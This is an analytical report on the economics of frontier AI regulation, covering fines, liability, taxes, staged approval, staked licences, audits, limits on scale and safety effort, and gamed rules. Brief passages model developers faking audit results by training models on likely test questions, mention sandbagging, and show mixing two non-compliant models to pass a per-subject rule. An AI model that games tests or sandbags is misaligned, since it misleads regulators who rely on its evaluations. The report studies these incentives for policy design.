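A developer knows more than the regulator about what it would gain by breaking a limit, and it has its own opinion of how dangerous its model is. Fines and taxes put a price on harm but let the developer decide whether to proceed, while staged approval gives that decision to the regulator. Staked licences require the developer to bet money on its own claims. The case for each rests on mathematical models and a few small experiments that did not involve frontier models.

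### When a fine is large enough

As in the running example, a fine F deters a developer that cares only about money if p × F exceeds G, where p is the developer's estimate of the chance of detection and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Legal caps can keep fines too low to deter violations. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the European Union does for large providers. If the developer gains $1 billion from a violation and is certain to be caught, it pays at most $0.6 billion and keeps at least $0.4 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the largest fine deters only violations worth less than $0.3 billion, and the cap would have to exceed 10% of turnover to deter the $1 billion violation.

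If a court confiscates the gain as well as imposing the fine, the condition becomes p × (G + F) > G. In the example, the chance of detection must then exceed 1/1.6, or 62.5%. But a court can't easily confiscate a lead over rivals or the knowledge gained from a forbidden training run. Turnover is also a poor guide to temptation, because a young company may have low sales but much to gain from reaching a new capability first.

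Closing a market can be a much stronger threat than a fine. If a violation carries a one-in-four chance of losing access to a market worth $5 billion in future profit, the expected loss is $1.25 billion, enough to deter a gain of $1 billion. The threat works only if the developer believes the regulator would carry it out, even when customers depend on the product.

### Harm larger than the company

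Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they have invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. A company therefore can't fully pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets, even if a court orders it to.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and would earn $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so it expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, and it releases the model. It would hold back only if it had more than $300 billion to lose.

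Raising the legal penalty doesn't help here, because the developer couldn't pay it. A regulator could instead charge the developer the expected damage of $10 billion before the release, and the developer would then decide not to release. This works only if the regulator has a defensible estimate of the 1% probability, and it becomes more complicated if the developer disagrees with that estimate.

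### Taxes when the developer is more optimistic

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer whose opinion of the risk is private and more optimistic than the regulator's. This developer starts from different odds but has no better evidence than the regulator, unlike the developer in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. The developer can release its product to some users in a first period, learn from what happens, and expand or withdraw in a second. A larger first release is more likely to reveal the risk, but it also exposes more people to it.

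An invented example shows how taxes fail. Each user values the product at 10 and pays the developer that price. The product is either harmless or causes 30 of damage to other people per user. The regulator thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it expects damage of 15 per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at only 20%, so it expects damage of 6. The chance that the first release reveals whether the product is harmful is the square root of the share of the population that receives it, so a release to 25% of people has a 50% chance of doing so. The two periods count equally.

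If the regulator and the developer agreed on the odds, taxing the developer for harm after it happens would produce the best outcome. But this developer expects to pay 6 per user in tax and earn 10 in revenue, so it releases to everyone at once, although the regulator expects a loss of 5 per user.

Taxing expected harm comes closer. The developer now pays 15 per user in the first period, so each tester costs it 5. In the second period, the tax falls to zero if the product has proved harmless. The developer thinks this is 80% likely, so it values a conclusive test at 8 per member of the population, while society values it at 5. As a result, it tests the product on 64% of the population when 25% would be best.

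| Policy | Share of people in the first release | Society's payoff per person, by the regulator's odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −10 |
| Tax on realised harm | 100% | 0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 64% | 0.8 |
| Best limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 25% | 1.25 |

A surcharge could correct the developer's excessive eagerness to test, but only if the regulator knew that the developer's estimate was 20%. If the regulator asked, the developer would have a reason to claim that it was as worried as everyone else, because it would then pay no surcharge.

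A single tax rate for all developers can't solve this problem either. A tax of 18 per tester would lead the developer in the example to test on 25% of people. A developer that shared the regulator's odds would test on only about 10%, and one that was certain of safety would test on 39%. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best uniform rate balances these errors across possible developers, so it generally misses the best test size for each. They also show that a tax would work if it confiscated all revenue from any developer that departed from the right test size, though in practice that is a limit enforced through the tax system.

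Limited liability adds another problem. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model it by capping each period's tax at that period's revenue, and assume for simplicity that both sides agree on the odds. Taxes on realised harm then fail in both periods, because the developer ignores any damage above the cap. Taxes on expected harm still work for the final release, because they reach the cap only when expected damage is at least as large as revenue, in which case society wants the product withdrawn anyway. But they fail for the test. In the example above, the tax could take only the 10 that each tester pays, so the developer would lose nothing by testing and would test on everyone.

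### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating the size of the release directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is below the product's value to users. Otherwise it caps the number of people in a test. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

In the example, the regulator caps the test at 25% of the population. Each additional tester adds 5 in expected net harm to society, and beyond 25% the extra chance of learning something is worth less than that. If the test shows that the product is harmless, the regulator approves it for everyone. If the test shows harm or is inconclusive, the product comes off the market.

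The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's opinion. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the cap permits, so they all test on exactly that number. This is why the rule can reach the social optimum in the model and ordinary taxes can't.

That optimum is calculated using the regulator's odds. If the developer's estimate of 20% were correct, immediate release would be worth 12 per person over the two periods and the two-stage rule only 5. Guerreiro and colleagues follow earlier economists in judging welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which may be wrong.

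The rule also depends on being able to reverse a release. If withdrawing the product undoes none of the harm, the test has no value in the theoretical model, and the regulator can only permit or forbid the product at the start. The release of a frontier model can be partly reversible. A developer can switch off its own service, but it can't recover stolen model weights or undo an attack that a tester carried out. The theoretical model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but a single malicious tester might cause a catastrophe.

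Developers sometimes limit a release on their own. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. This example makes it more plausible that developers may test voluntarily, as the paper assumes, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic chose the release size that would have been best for society.

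The paper's conclusion would change if developers knew much more than regulators and the two mostly agreed about the risk. Making developers pay for harm after it occurs would then work well, provided they could afford it and courts could trace the harm to a particular AI model. The paper suggests that this helps explain why the United States has relied more on lawsuits while Europe has moved toward bans and supervised testing. That is an interpretation, since the paper's own model doesn't test why either chose its approach. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

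### Approval as a wider system

Medicines regulation already works in stages. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They argue that a simple copy of medicines regulation would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, many of the harms are unknown, the risks can spread from one place to another, and several companies may contribute to one AI system.

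These objections also apply to the two-stage rule, whose model assumes one fixed product and a test that can reveal the harm. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties with approval.

Drug regulators require a minimum amount of evidence because companies would otherwise do too little research, whereas the two-stage rule limits testing because the developer earns money from every tester. A frontier developer might want both many paying users in a preview and as few probing questions as possible about dangerous skills. A regulator would then need to set a maximum for exposure and a minimum for evidence.

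### Licences that the developer bets on

A regulator can also make the developer risk money on its claim to be safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a developer pays a fee, C, to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the developer may earn, from zero to a ceiling R, depending on how its model performs in tests. The regulator sees only the test results, while the developer knows how well its model usually performs.

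Under a good menu, a developer that breaks the rule must expect to earn no more from any licence than its fee, so that it has no reason to enter, and a developer that complies must expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence.

The simplest licence pays R for passing a test and nothing for failing it. Suppose R is $10 billion and a non-compliant model passes 5% of the time. The fee must then be at least $500 million, which is what a non-compliant developer would expect to earn from the licence. A compliant developer whose model passes 95% of the time expects to earn $9.5 billion, so it is willing to pay the fee. If a non-compliant model were twice as likely to pass, the fee would have to double. Unlike damages, the fee is due before anything goes wrong, so the developer can't escape it by going bankrupt.

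### Which rules a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary.

Suppose half of the test questions concern cyberattacks and half concern biological weapons, and a failure is an answer that gives dangerous help. A rule that the overall failure rate must be below 10% is enforceable because if two models both have failure rates of 10% or more, any mixture of them does too.

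A rule that the failure rate must be below 10% in each subject cannot be enforced in this way. Suppose one model fails 16% of the cyber questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the reverse. Both models break the rule, but a developer that sends each question to one of them at random has a failure rate of 8% in both subjects, which complies.

No menu can handle this case, because under any licence the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two bad models' expected earnings. If neither bad model's expected earnings exceed the fee, the mixture's don't either, so a compliant developer stays out. If the mixture's expected earnings do exceed the fee, then so do those of at least one of the bad models under the same licence.

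The other half of the proof starts with any compliant model. Its distribution of results lies outside the credal set, and a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a flat boundary separates the two. This boundary defines a way of scoring test results that gives the compliant model a higher average score than any non-compliant one. The regulator can rescale the scores into payments between zero and R so that the highest expected payment for a non-compliant model equals the fee and the expected payment for the compliant model exceeds it. Doing this for every compliant model produces the menu.

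The result is a problem for safety rules because they are often checklists. A regulator could make the two-subject rule enforceable by requiring the two failure rates to add up to less than 10%. That would exclude the mixture, but also a model that failed 6% in each subject, which the original rule allowed. The theorem covers only regulators that see nothing but test results, so the regulator could instead use an auditor with enough access to discover that the developer was switching between two models.

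### A small bet

The developer can also choose how boldly to bet. Suppose a model must pass more than 90% of safety questions, and the developer pays a fee of $10 million. After each question, the regulator multiplies the value of the licence by:

1 + λ(result − 0.9)

The result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the developer picks λ in advance. With λ = 1, a pass multiplies the value by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If a model passes exactly 90% of the time, the value stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

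| True pass rate | Average multiplier per question | Average licence value after ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | $3.5 million |
| 90% | 1.00 | $10 million |
| 98% | 1.08 | $21.6 million |

Developers face a lot of risk that the averages don't show. The model with a 98% pass rate has an 82% chance of passing all ten questions, in which case the licence is worth $25.9 million. If it fails just one, the licence is worth only $2.4 million. A cautious developer could choose λ = 0.5, so that one failure would leave it with $8.5 million, but its average would fall to $14.8 million. The theorem assumes that developers care only about averages, but a small company with a safe model might reasonably refuse to take this risk.

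The scheme also relies on the developer's own beliefs, as a tax on realised harm does. If a developer wrongly thinks its 80% model passes 98% of the time, it will pay the fee and enter. The scheme's advantage over the tax, which sandbagging would remove, is that the developer loses its money when the model fails a test, possibly before the model has hurt anyone.

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In one simulation, a developer mixed three forbidden distributions. A regulator that tested against each of them separately granted the developer a profitable licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not. Another experiment used two image classifiers that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, and the non-compliant one relied on the background. With a fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, the compliant classifier's licence reached the ceiling, while the other's never recovered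 the fee.

The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups. The rule kept violators out, but it also discouraged some developers just inside the limit, because the regulator's statistic overstated their gaps. All three experiments support the mathematics in simple settings, but they don't show that a regulator could limit a frontier developer's revenue to the amount on its licence, which the scheme requires.

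### What a developer learns when no audit comes

Deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks detection is, and the developer revises this estimate as audits happen or fail to happen. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out audits. The paper is purely theoretical and deals with regulated firms in general.

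The inspector may be constrained, in which case it rarely manages an audit however willing it is. Otherwise it is functioning and can make audits more likely by working harder. The firm sees whether an audit takes place but not how hard the inspector tried. If μ is the firm's estimate of the chance that the inspector is constrained, q is the constrained inspector's audit rate and p is the overall chance of an audit that the firm expects, a period without an audit changes the estimate to:

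μ(1 − q)/(1 − p)

The new estimate is higher whenever a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning one.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, the firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one. An audit detects 90% of violations. A firm that looks only at the current period therefore breaks the rule if it thinks the chance of an audit is below 1/(0.9 × 5), or about 22%. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one that works as hard as possible audits 80% of the time. If the firm initially thinks the two are equally likely, it expects an audit 41% of the time and complies.

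After one missed audit, the firm believes there is an 83% chance that the inspector is constrained and only a 15% chance of an audit, which is too low to deter it. The inspector may be functioning and working as hard as it can, but the firm can't see that. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap.

Firms that care about the future may comply for longer, because in this model a detected violation ends the relationship and all its future profits. For firms that discount each period's payoff by half, Lukyanov proves that 61 missed audits in a row are enough to produce the trap in the example, in any equilibrium. For a discount of 10% the number is 575, and for 1% it is 9,892. The proof guarantees the trap at these lengths, but it could begin much sooner. A clean audit, meaning one that finds nothing, can interrupt the process. After one missed audit,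 a clean one would raise the expected rate from 15% to about 71%, if a functioning inspector kept working hard.

A higher minimum audit rate makes silence less damaging. The table compares the example with a system that has the same initial average audit rate, but in which the constrained inspector audits 10% of the time and the functioning one 72%.

| Missed audits in a row | Expected audit rate, 2% or 80% | Expected audit rate, 10% or 72% |
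|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |

With the higher minimum, the firm still expects enough audits to deter it after one missed audit, but not after two. Lukyanov proves that raising the minimum in this way always leaves the expected rate higher after a run of missed audits, provided the starting average is fixed and a functioning inspector works hard. In the example, a minimum of 23% would deter the firm whatever it believed about the inspector.

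The benefit to society may be small if the minimum rises only slightly. In another of Lukyanov's examples, the minimum rises from 10% to 10.6% while the maximum falls from 70% to 40%, and expected losses over two periods fall by about 0.2%. Even that gain occurs only if the harm from an undetected violation is large compared with the cost of auditing. Whether the change is affordable also depends on the cost of equipping a weak inspector.

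A frontier AI developer can infer less about its regulator from a period without inspections when audits follow a fixed schedule, such as the yearly audits in the Illinois law, than when officials choose whether to inspect, as in the European Union. If the European Commission went several years without evaluating a developer's models, the developer could reasonably conclude that the Commission lacked the staff, even if its officials were trying hard to evaluate them.

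## How a limit changes the developer's safety effort

So far, a limit has changed how far the developer expands but not how much it spends on safety. In a simple model, a limit also reduces safety spending, because a company that can't expand has less reason to pay for expanding safely. This is a common objection to limits, but lower spending doesn't always mean more harm, and a regulator can write a limit that increases spending. The results below come from the running example and other invented models, and nobody has measured how a frontier developer's safety spending responds to a limit.

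### Why effort depends on scale

Suppose the developer bears a quarter of the harm it causes. Harm per unit of scale starts at 6 and falls by k for each unit of safety effort, so h = 6 − ke. The number k measures how productive the effort is. Effort costs e²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. The developer's payoff is:

10L − L²/2 − ¼(6 − ke)L − e²/2

At a given scale, a little more effort saves the developer kL/4 per unit and costs it e per unit. It stops where the two are equal:

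e = 0.25kL

A limit that halves the developer's scale also halves its safety effort. At any scale, society would want about four times as much effort, because society bears all of the harm. Without a limit, the developer expands to L = 8.5/(1 − k²/16), where one more unit of scale is worth nothing to it.

The link between effort and scale depends on what kind of safety work the developer does. The cost e²/2 describes work that the developer does once to protect every use of the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Other work, such as having people review suspicious conversations, costs more as use grows. If all safety work were of this second kind and cost Le²/2, the developer would choose e = k/4 at every scale, and a limit would not reduce its effort. Frontier developers do both kinds, so the formula e = 0.25kL probably overstates how much a limit reduces effort.

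Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar link in a more detailed model, in which a company sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Accidents become more frequent as people use the language model more, while the cost of safety training depends only on the amount of training data. A larger market therefore makes the same training more worthwhile, and safety investment never falls as the market grows. Tsoy covers errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, for which the link may be much weaker.

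### Less effort and less harm

When k = 1, the developer chooses a scale of 9.1 and an effort of 2.3 if there is no limit. Limiting scale to 4 cuts its effort to 1, so each unit of scale does more harm, but total harm (hL) still falls from 33.8 to 20 because the scale is much smaller.

| Policy, k = 1 | Scale | Effort | Harm per unit | Total harm | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 33.8 | 13.1 |
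| Limit of 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 30.0 | 14.2 |
| Limit of 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 11.5 |

Critics of limits describe this trade-off. It is a real drawback, but the limit may still reduce risk.

A regulator that took h = 6 as fixed would set a limit of 4, and society would be slightly worse off than with no limit, because the lost benefits of development, 17.6, exceed the combined reduction in harm and saving on effort. If a unit of harm counted about 12% more than a unit of benefit, the limit of 4 would be better than no limit. When the regulator allows for the developer's response, the best fixed limit is 7.1.

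### When a limit backfires

When k = 1.5, effort is so productive that the developer removes 93% of the harm per unit out of self-interest alone. A limit takes away much of its reason to do so.

| Limit, k = 1.5 | Effort | Harm per unit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scale of 9.9) | 3.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

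Harm is highest at a limit of 5.3, where it is almost four times as high as with no limit. Only limits below about 0.8 lead to less harm than no limit, and limits that low are close to a ban.

The condition for backfire follows from total harm under a fixed limit:

hL = 6L − k²L²/4

Tightening the limit by one small unit removes the harm h that unit would have done, but it also reduces effort by k/4, which adds k²/4 to the harm from each of the L remaining units. Total harm therefore rises if k²L/4 is greater than h, that is, if L is above 12/k². At k = 1 this threshold is 12, which is higher than the developer would ever choose, so every binding limit reduces harm. At k = 1.5 the threshold is 5.3.

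In this model, a slight limit therefore raises total harm if the developer's own effort already removes more than half of the harm per unit, which happens when k is above about 1.14. (Above about 1.55, the unregulated developer would remove all of the harm.) Stricter limits can still reduce total harm. At k = 1.25, limits between 5.9 and 9.4 raise it, while limits below 5.9 reduce it. A regulator that compromised on a loose limit could do more damage than one that set a strict limit or none.

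Before ruling out a backfire, the regulator would need some evidence about whether frontier developers remove more than half of the catastrophic risk out of self-interest. A defender of limits could reasonably doubt that they do, but an audit that records only the current level of harm doesn't show how the developer would behave under a limit.

### When nobody knows how productive effort is

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the productivity of safety research as a central unknown in deciding how fast AI should advance. Its numerical scenario uses other people's judgements instead of estimates from data, and a regulator in the running example would have no better source for k.

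Suppose k may be 1 or 1.5. Under a fixed limit that binds, society's payoff is:

4L − (1/2 − 7k²/32)L²

Max-min sets a limit of 7.1. Society does worse with k = 1 than with k = 1.5 at every limit, so max-min looks only at k = 1 and picks the limit that is best in that case. Minimax regret sets no limit. If k is 1, leaving the developer alone costs society only 1.1 compared with the best limit. If k is 1.5, the limit of 7.1 costs it about 11 compared with leaving the developer alone. (Limits above about 9.6 have the same largest regret as no limit, but they never do better in either case.)

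The advice changes if the pessimistic case is worse. In the next table, the harm per unit before any effort stays at 6 for k = 1.5 but rises for k = 1.

| Harm per unit before effort, if k = 1 | Cost of having no limit, if k = 1 | Max-min limit | Minimax-regret limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 7.1 | None |
| 8 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 18.0 | 0 | 6.7 |

As the possible harm grows, a regulator using max-min soon chooses a ban. A regulator using minimax regret also begins to set a limit, because the harm from leaving a dangerous developer alone is now large enough to weigh against the loss from restraining a careful one. The risk that a limit will backfire is therefore a good argument against setting one when the possible harm is moderate, but a weaker argument when the harm might be severe.

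### A limit that rewards effort

A fixed limit weakens effort because the developer gets the same scale whether or not it works on safety. A contingent limit can make extra scale the reward for safety work. Return to k = 1 and suppose the regulator sets:

L = 3.5 + 0.5e

A developer that makes an effort of 1, as it would under the fixed limit of 4, is still allowed a scale of 4. Each further unit of effort raises the allowed scale by half a unit, so the developer now has two reasons to work on safety. At the scale it ends up choosing, one more unit of effort reduces the harm it bears by 1.3. The extra half unit of scale is worth another 2.1 because the developer badly wants to expand. It therefore raises its effort until the next unit would cost it 3.4, the sum of these two benefits.

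Effort rises to 3.4, compared with 2.3 under no limit and 1 under the fixed limit. Scale is 5.2, and total harm falls to 13.6. A fixed limit of 5.2 would leave harm at 24.4, so most of the improvement over that limit comes from the reward rather than the scale. Society's payoff is 19.1, higher than under any fixed limit. The developer's payoff is 29.3, compared with 26.5 under the fixed limit of 4 and 38.5 under no limit.

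The same rule avoids the backfire at k = 1.5. The developer chooses an effort of 4, which removes all the harm, and gets a scale of 5.5. But society's payoff is 31.9, compared with 38.8 without a limit, because the rule holds back a developer that was already fairly safe. A regulator that knew k would use a looser rule.

The promise of extra scale has to be credible, and here the regulator has no reason to allow less than it promised. Once the developer's effort has reduced h to 2.6, the best scale for society is 7.4, so the regulator would be tempted to allow more than it promised. If the developer expected the regulator to set L = 10 − h after seeing the result, effort would be 3.7 and society's payoff would be 22.7. Total harm would be higher, at 17.9, because of the larger scale.

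AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* makes a related case for rewards, arguing that positive incentives for safety are more realistic than strict rules in the current political climate and could help bring about stronger regulation later. In the example, however, the reward works only because a limit is already holding down the developer's scale. A regulator that has restricted nothing has no extra scale to offer, and would need to offer money or some other benefit instead.

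### Spending to look safe

The contingent limit above assumes that the regulator can see e. If it relies on an audit, the developer can also spend money on making the audit go well, such as by training a model on likely test questions. Let g be the appearance of effort that the developer buys in this way, at a cost of g²/(2γ). At γ = 1, looking safe costs as much as being safe, and at γ = 4 it costs a quarter as much. The auditor can't tell e from g, so the limit becomes:

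L = 3.5 + 0.5(e + g)

| Policy, k = 1 | Real effort | Apparent effort, g | Scale | Total harm | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent limit, no faking | 3.4 | 0 | 5.2 | 13.6 | 19.1 |
| Contingent limit, γ = 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Contingent limit, γ = 4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| Fixed limit of 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 11.5 |

Faking does damage by giving the developer scale it hasn't earned and by making real effort less attractive, because a developer that already has more scale gains less from the next unit of scale. At γ = 4, total harm is 22.3, which is higher than under the fixed limit, which faking can't raise. If faking cost almost nothing, the developer would return to a scale of 9.1 and do as much harm as with no limit.

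The contingent limit still gives society a higher payoff than the fixed one at γ = 4, because the benefits of the extra scale outweigh the extra harm. The fixed limit would be better only if a unit of harm counted at least about 3.4 times as much as a unit of benefit. Someone worried about catastrophe might well weigh harm that heavily. If only total harm is considered, the contingent limit is better as long as looking safe costs at least about 40% as much as being safe.

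A regulator that suspects faking could start from a lower allowance. With L = 1.5 + 0.5(e + g) and γ = 4, total harm falls to 17.9. But the developer now values extra scale more, so it raises its faking, g, from 4.3 to 6.2, and society's payoff falls to 15.1. Faking biases the audit, as in the earlier examples, but the size of the bias now depends on the rule, so subtracting the old bias doesn't work. Making faking harder works better, for instance by keeping test questions secret.

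Luck can have a similar effect to faking. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies engineers who propose changes to a product and earn a bonus when a change passes a noisy test. Under a common pass mark, a change that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing, so an engineer who tries 40 such changes has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A developer whose limit rises whenever a new safeguard passes a test would have the same reason to submit weak safeguards.

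Liu and colleagues show that some harmful trials remain profitable for an engineer even when pay depends on a change's long-run value, because the engineer can lose only a limited amount if the change turns out badly. In some cases the best contract combines a share of long-run value with a bonus for passing. Their model doesn't concern AI, but a frontier developer's liability is limited in a similar way.

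### Firms that learn where the line is

A clear rule is easier for a company to obey, but it also shows the company exactly how little it must do to comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) examines this by simulating 80 firms that face a legal cap on risk. Each firm picks one of seven strategies, from exceeding the standard to openly breaking it. Firms learn from their own profits and copy successful rivals. The regulator's rule is either ambiguous or "computable", meaning a machine can read it and test whether a firm complies. Each version ran 30 times, and the results below come from the last 30% of each run.

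| Rule | Share of firms just inside the legal line | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Computable, fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Computable, updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Computable, updated, with safeguards against gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Making the fixed rule clearer moved firms closer to the line and increased harm by about 15%. Updating the rule when harm or clustering rose helped only slightly, because firms kept searching for the new line. The safeguards helped more, without changing the expected number of audits. The regulator partly randomized which firms it audited and also checked outcomes, so it could act against a firm that caused harm even if the firm was technically inside the line.

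The check on outcomes accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised harm only to 0.179. With neither safeguard but a third more audits, harm was 0.196. Even with both safeguards, about 80% of firms used strategies close to the line or exploited loopholes, and harm was no lower than under the ambiguous rule.

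The paper uses invented figures for the firms' costs and the harm from each strategy, and it presents its results as a possible mechanism, not an estimate of real behaviour. The main lesson for frontier AI is that the regulator should make permission to scale further depend on results that are hard to fake. For catastrophic risks, the regulator would have to use near misses and test results, which a developer can influence more easily.

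### Two firms that share the work

A weak rule can also backfire when two firms divide the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and an application firm that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer invests first, the application firm adds to what it receives, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for one or both of them. A floor backfires if the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

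Laufer and colleagues give an example in which each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 1 unit of revenue, and a contribution of x to safety costs x². In the table, the two sides always split the revenue equally. With no rule, each side contributes 0.25 because it pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only half of the revenue from it.

| Safety floor | Developer's contribution | Firm's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
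|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the firm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the example, a floor of 0.4 for the firm makes the product less safe than the 0.5 it reaches without a floor, even though the firm complies fully. The floor guarantees the developer that the firm will bring the product up to 0.4 whatever it receives, so the developer stops contributing, saves the cost and still collects half of the revenue. Any floor for the firm between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

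A floor of 1 for the firm alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the firm in business and takes all the profit. With floors for both, safety doubles and the developer and the firm each earn more than with no rule. A promise between them would not have achieved this without a rule to make it binding, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the firm would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by adding the agreed 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

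They prove that both effects are common within their family of models, where costs rise with the square of investment and firms invest in both performance and safety. Whenever both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation, some weak floor for the application firm backfires. Some pair of slightly higher floors benefits both firms, provided that safety work and performance work don't affect each other's cost too strongly. A floor for the developer alone never backfires, and neither does one above the level of safety the product would have reached without regulation. Letting the firms renegotiate their revenue shares doesn't remove the backfire.

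Tsoy reaches the opposite conclusion about weak rules. In that model, a minimum standard for the application firms never reduces anyone's safety investment, and a standard below the level the market already provides changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference to the more detailed treatment of competition, bargaining and costs. The important assumption seems to be how an application firm responds when the developer contributes less. In Tsoy's model, the firm makes up the shortfall without a rule, because accidents are costly to it and it has a target level of safety. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firm adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer contributes, so only a rule makes it cover the gap, and the developer can exploit that rule.

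Real firms probably differ. A hospital supplier that fears lawsuits may insist on a certain level of safety, while a small company building a chatbot may lack the skill to notice what the developer left out. Neither model has been fitted to data, and both assume that everyone who stays in the market obeys the rule. Tsoy also finds that strict standards reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

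In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. He compares a rule for application firms alone to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. American state laws on frontier AI apply to the developer directly, so they don't carry this particular risk of backfiring. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and application firms, and its effect on safety would depend on how strict each set of duties is.

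### Measures that cost little

Some measures may reduce risk while barely slowing innovation, which would make the trade-off less important. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on preparing to regulate well later. They recommend requiring developers to publish safety information and report more sensitive details to the government. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers, more government testing of models, independent audits and better security against theft. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

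They cite a proposed federal reporting rule as an example of how light such duties can be. The United States abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They say it amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. This description leaves out the work of preparing the test results and security details in the email, though a careful developer would do much of that work anyway. Audits cost more, but even a level 2 audit would be a small expense for a developer large enough to fall under the Illinois law.

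For the claim to hold, the measures must reduce risk as well as have a low cost. In the running example, a report to the regulator does not by itself change the developer's gains, costs or share of the harm, so with k = 1 total harm remains 33.8.

Reports can help if they improve the regulator's later decisions. Suppose k = 1 and k = 1.5 are equally likely, and harm before effort is 6 per unit either way. A regulator that maximises society's average payoff sets no limit and gets 26.0. If it learned the true k first, it would set a limit of 7.1 when k was 1, and the average would rise by only 0.5, to 26.5. But if harm before effort were 10 per unit when k was 1, the average with no limit would be 10.4. A regulator that knew k would then ban development when k was 1 and set no limit when k was 1.5, which would raise the average to 19.4. Information is therefore far more valuable when the possible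 harm is large, which supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on gathering it early.

Disclosure could also make the developer bear more of the harm it causes, if customers, investors and courts learn about poor safety work. Suppose disclosure raised the developer's share from a quarter to a third, with k = 1 and harm before effort back at 6. Effort would rise from 2.3 to 3, total harm would fall from 33.8 to 27, and scale would fall only from 9.1 to 9.0. The developer's payoff would fall by about 7%. This is close to the free improvement that Winter and Bullock describe, and it doesn't require a limit. There is no evidence yet that transparency laws have changed any frontier developer's share of the harm. Disclosure may also encourage developers to spend money on looking safe if outsiders can't check what they disclose.

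Winter and Bullock note that AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the federal reporting rule, and that some leading developers have asked for mandatory audits. This is good evidence that the companies expect the burden to be small, but weaker evidence that the measures would reduce risk, since a company has little reason to oppose a duty that leaves its plans unchanged.

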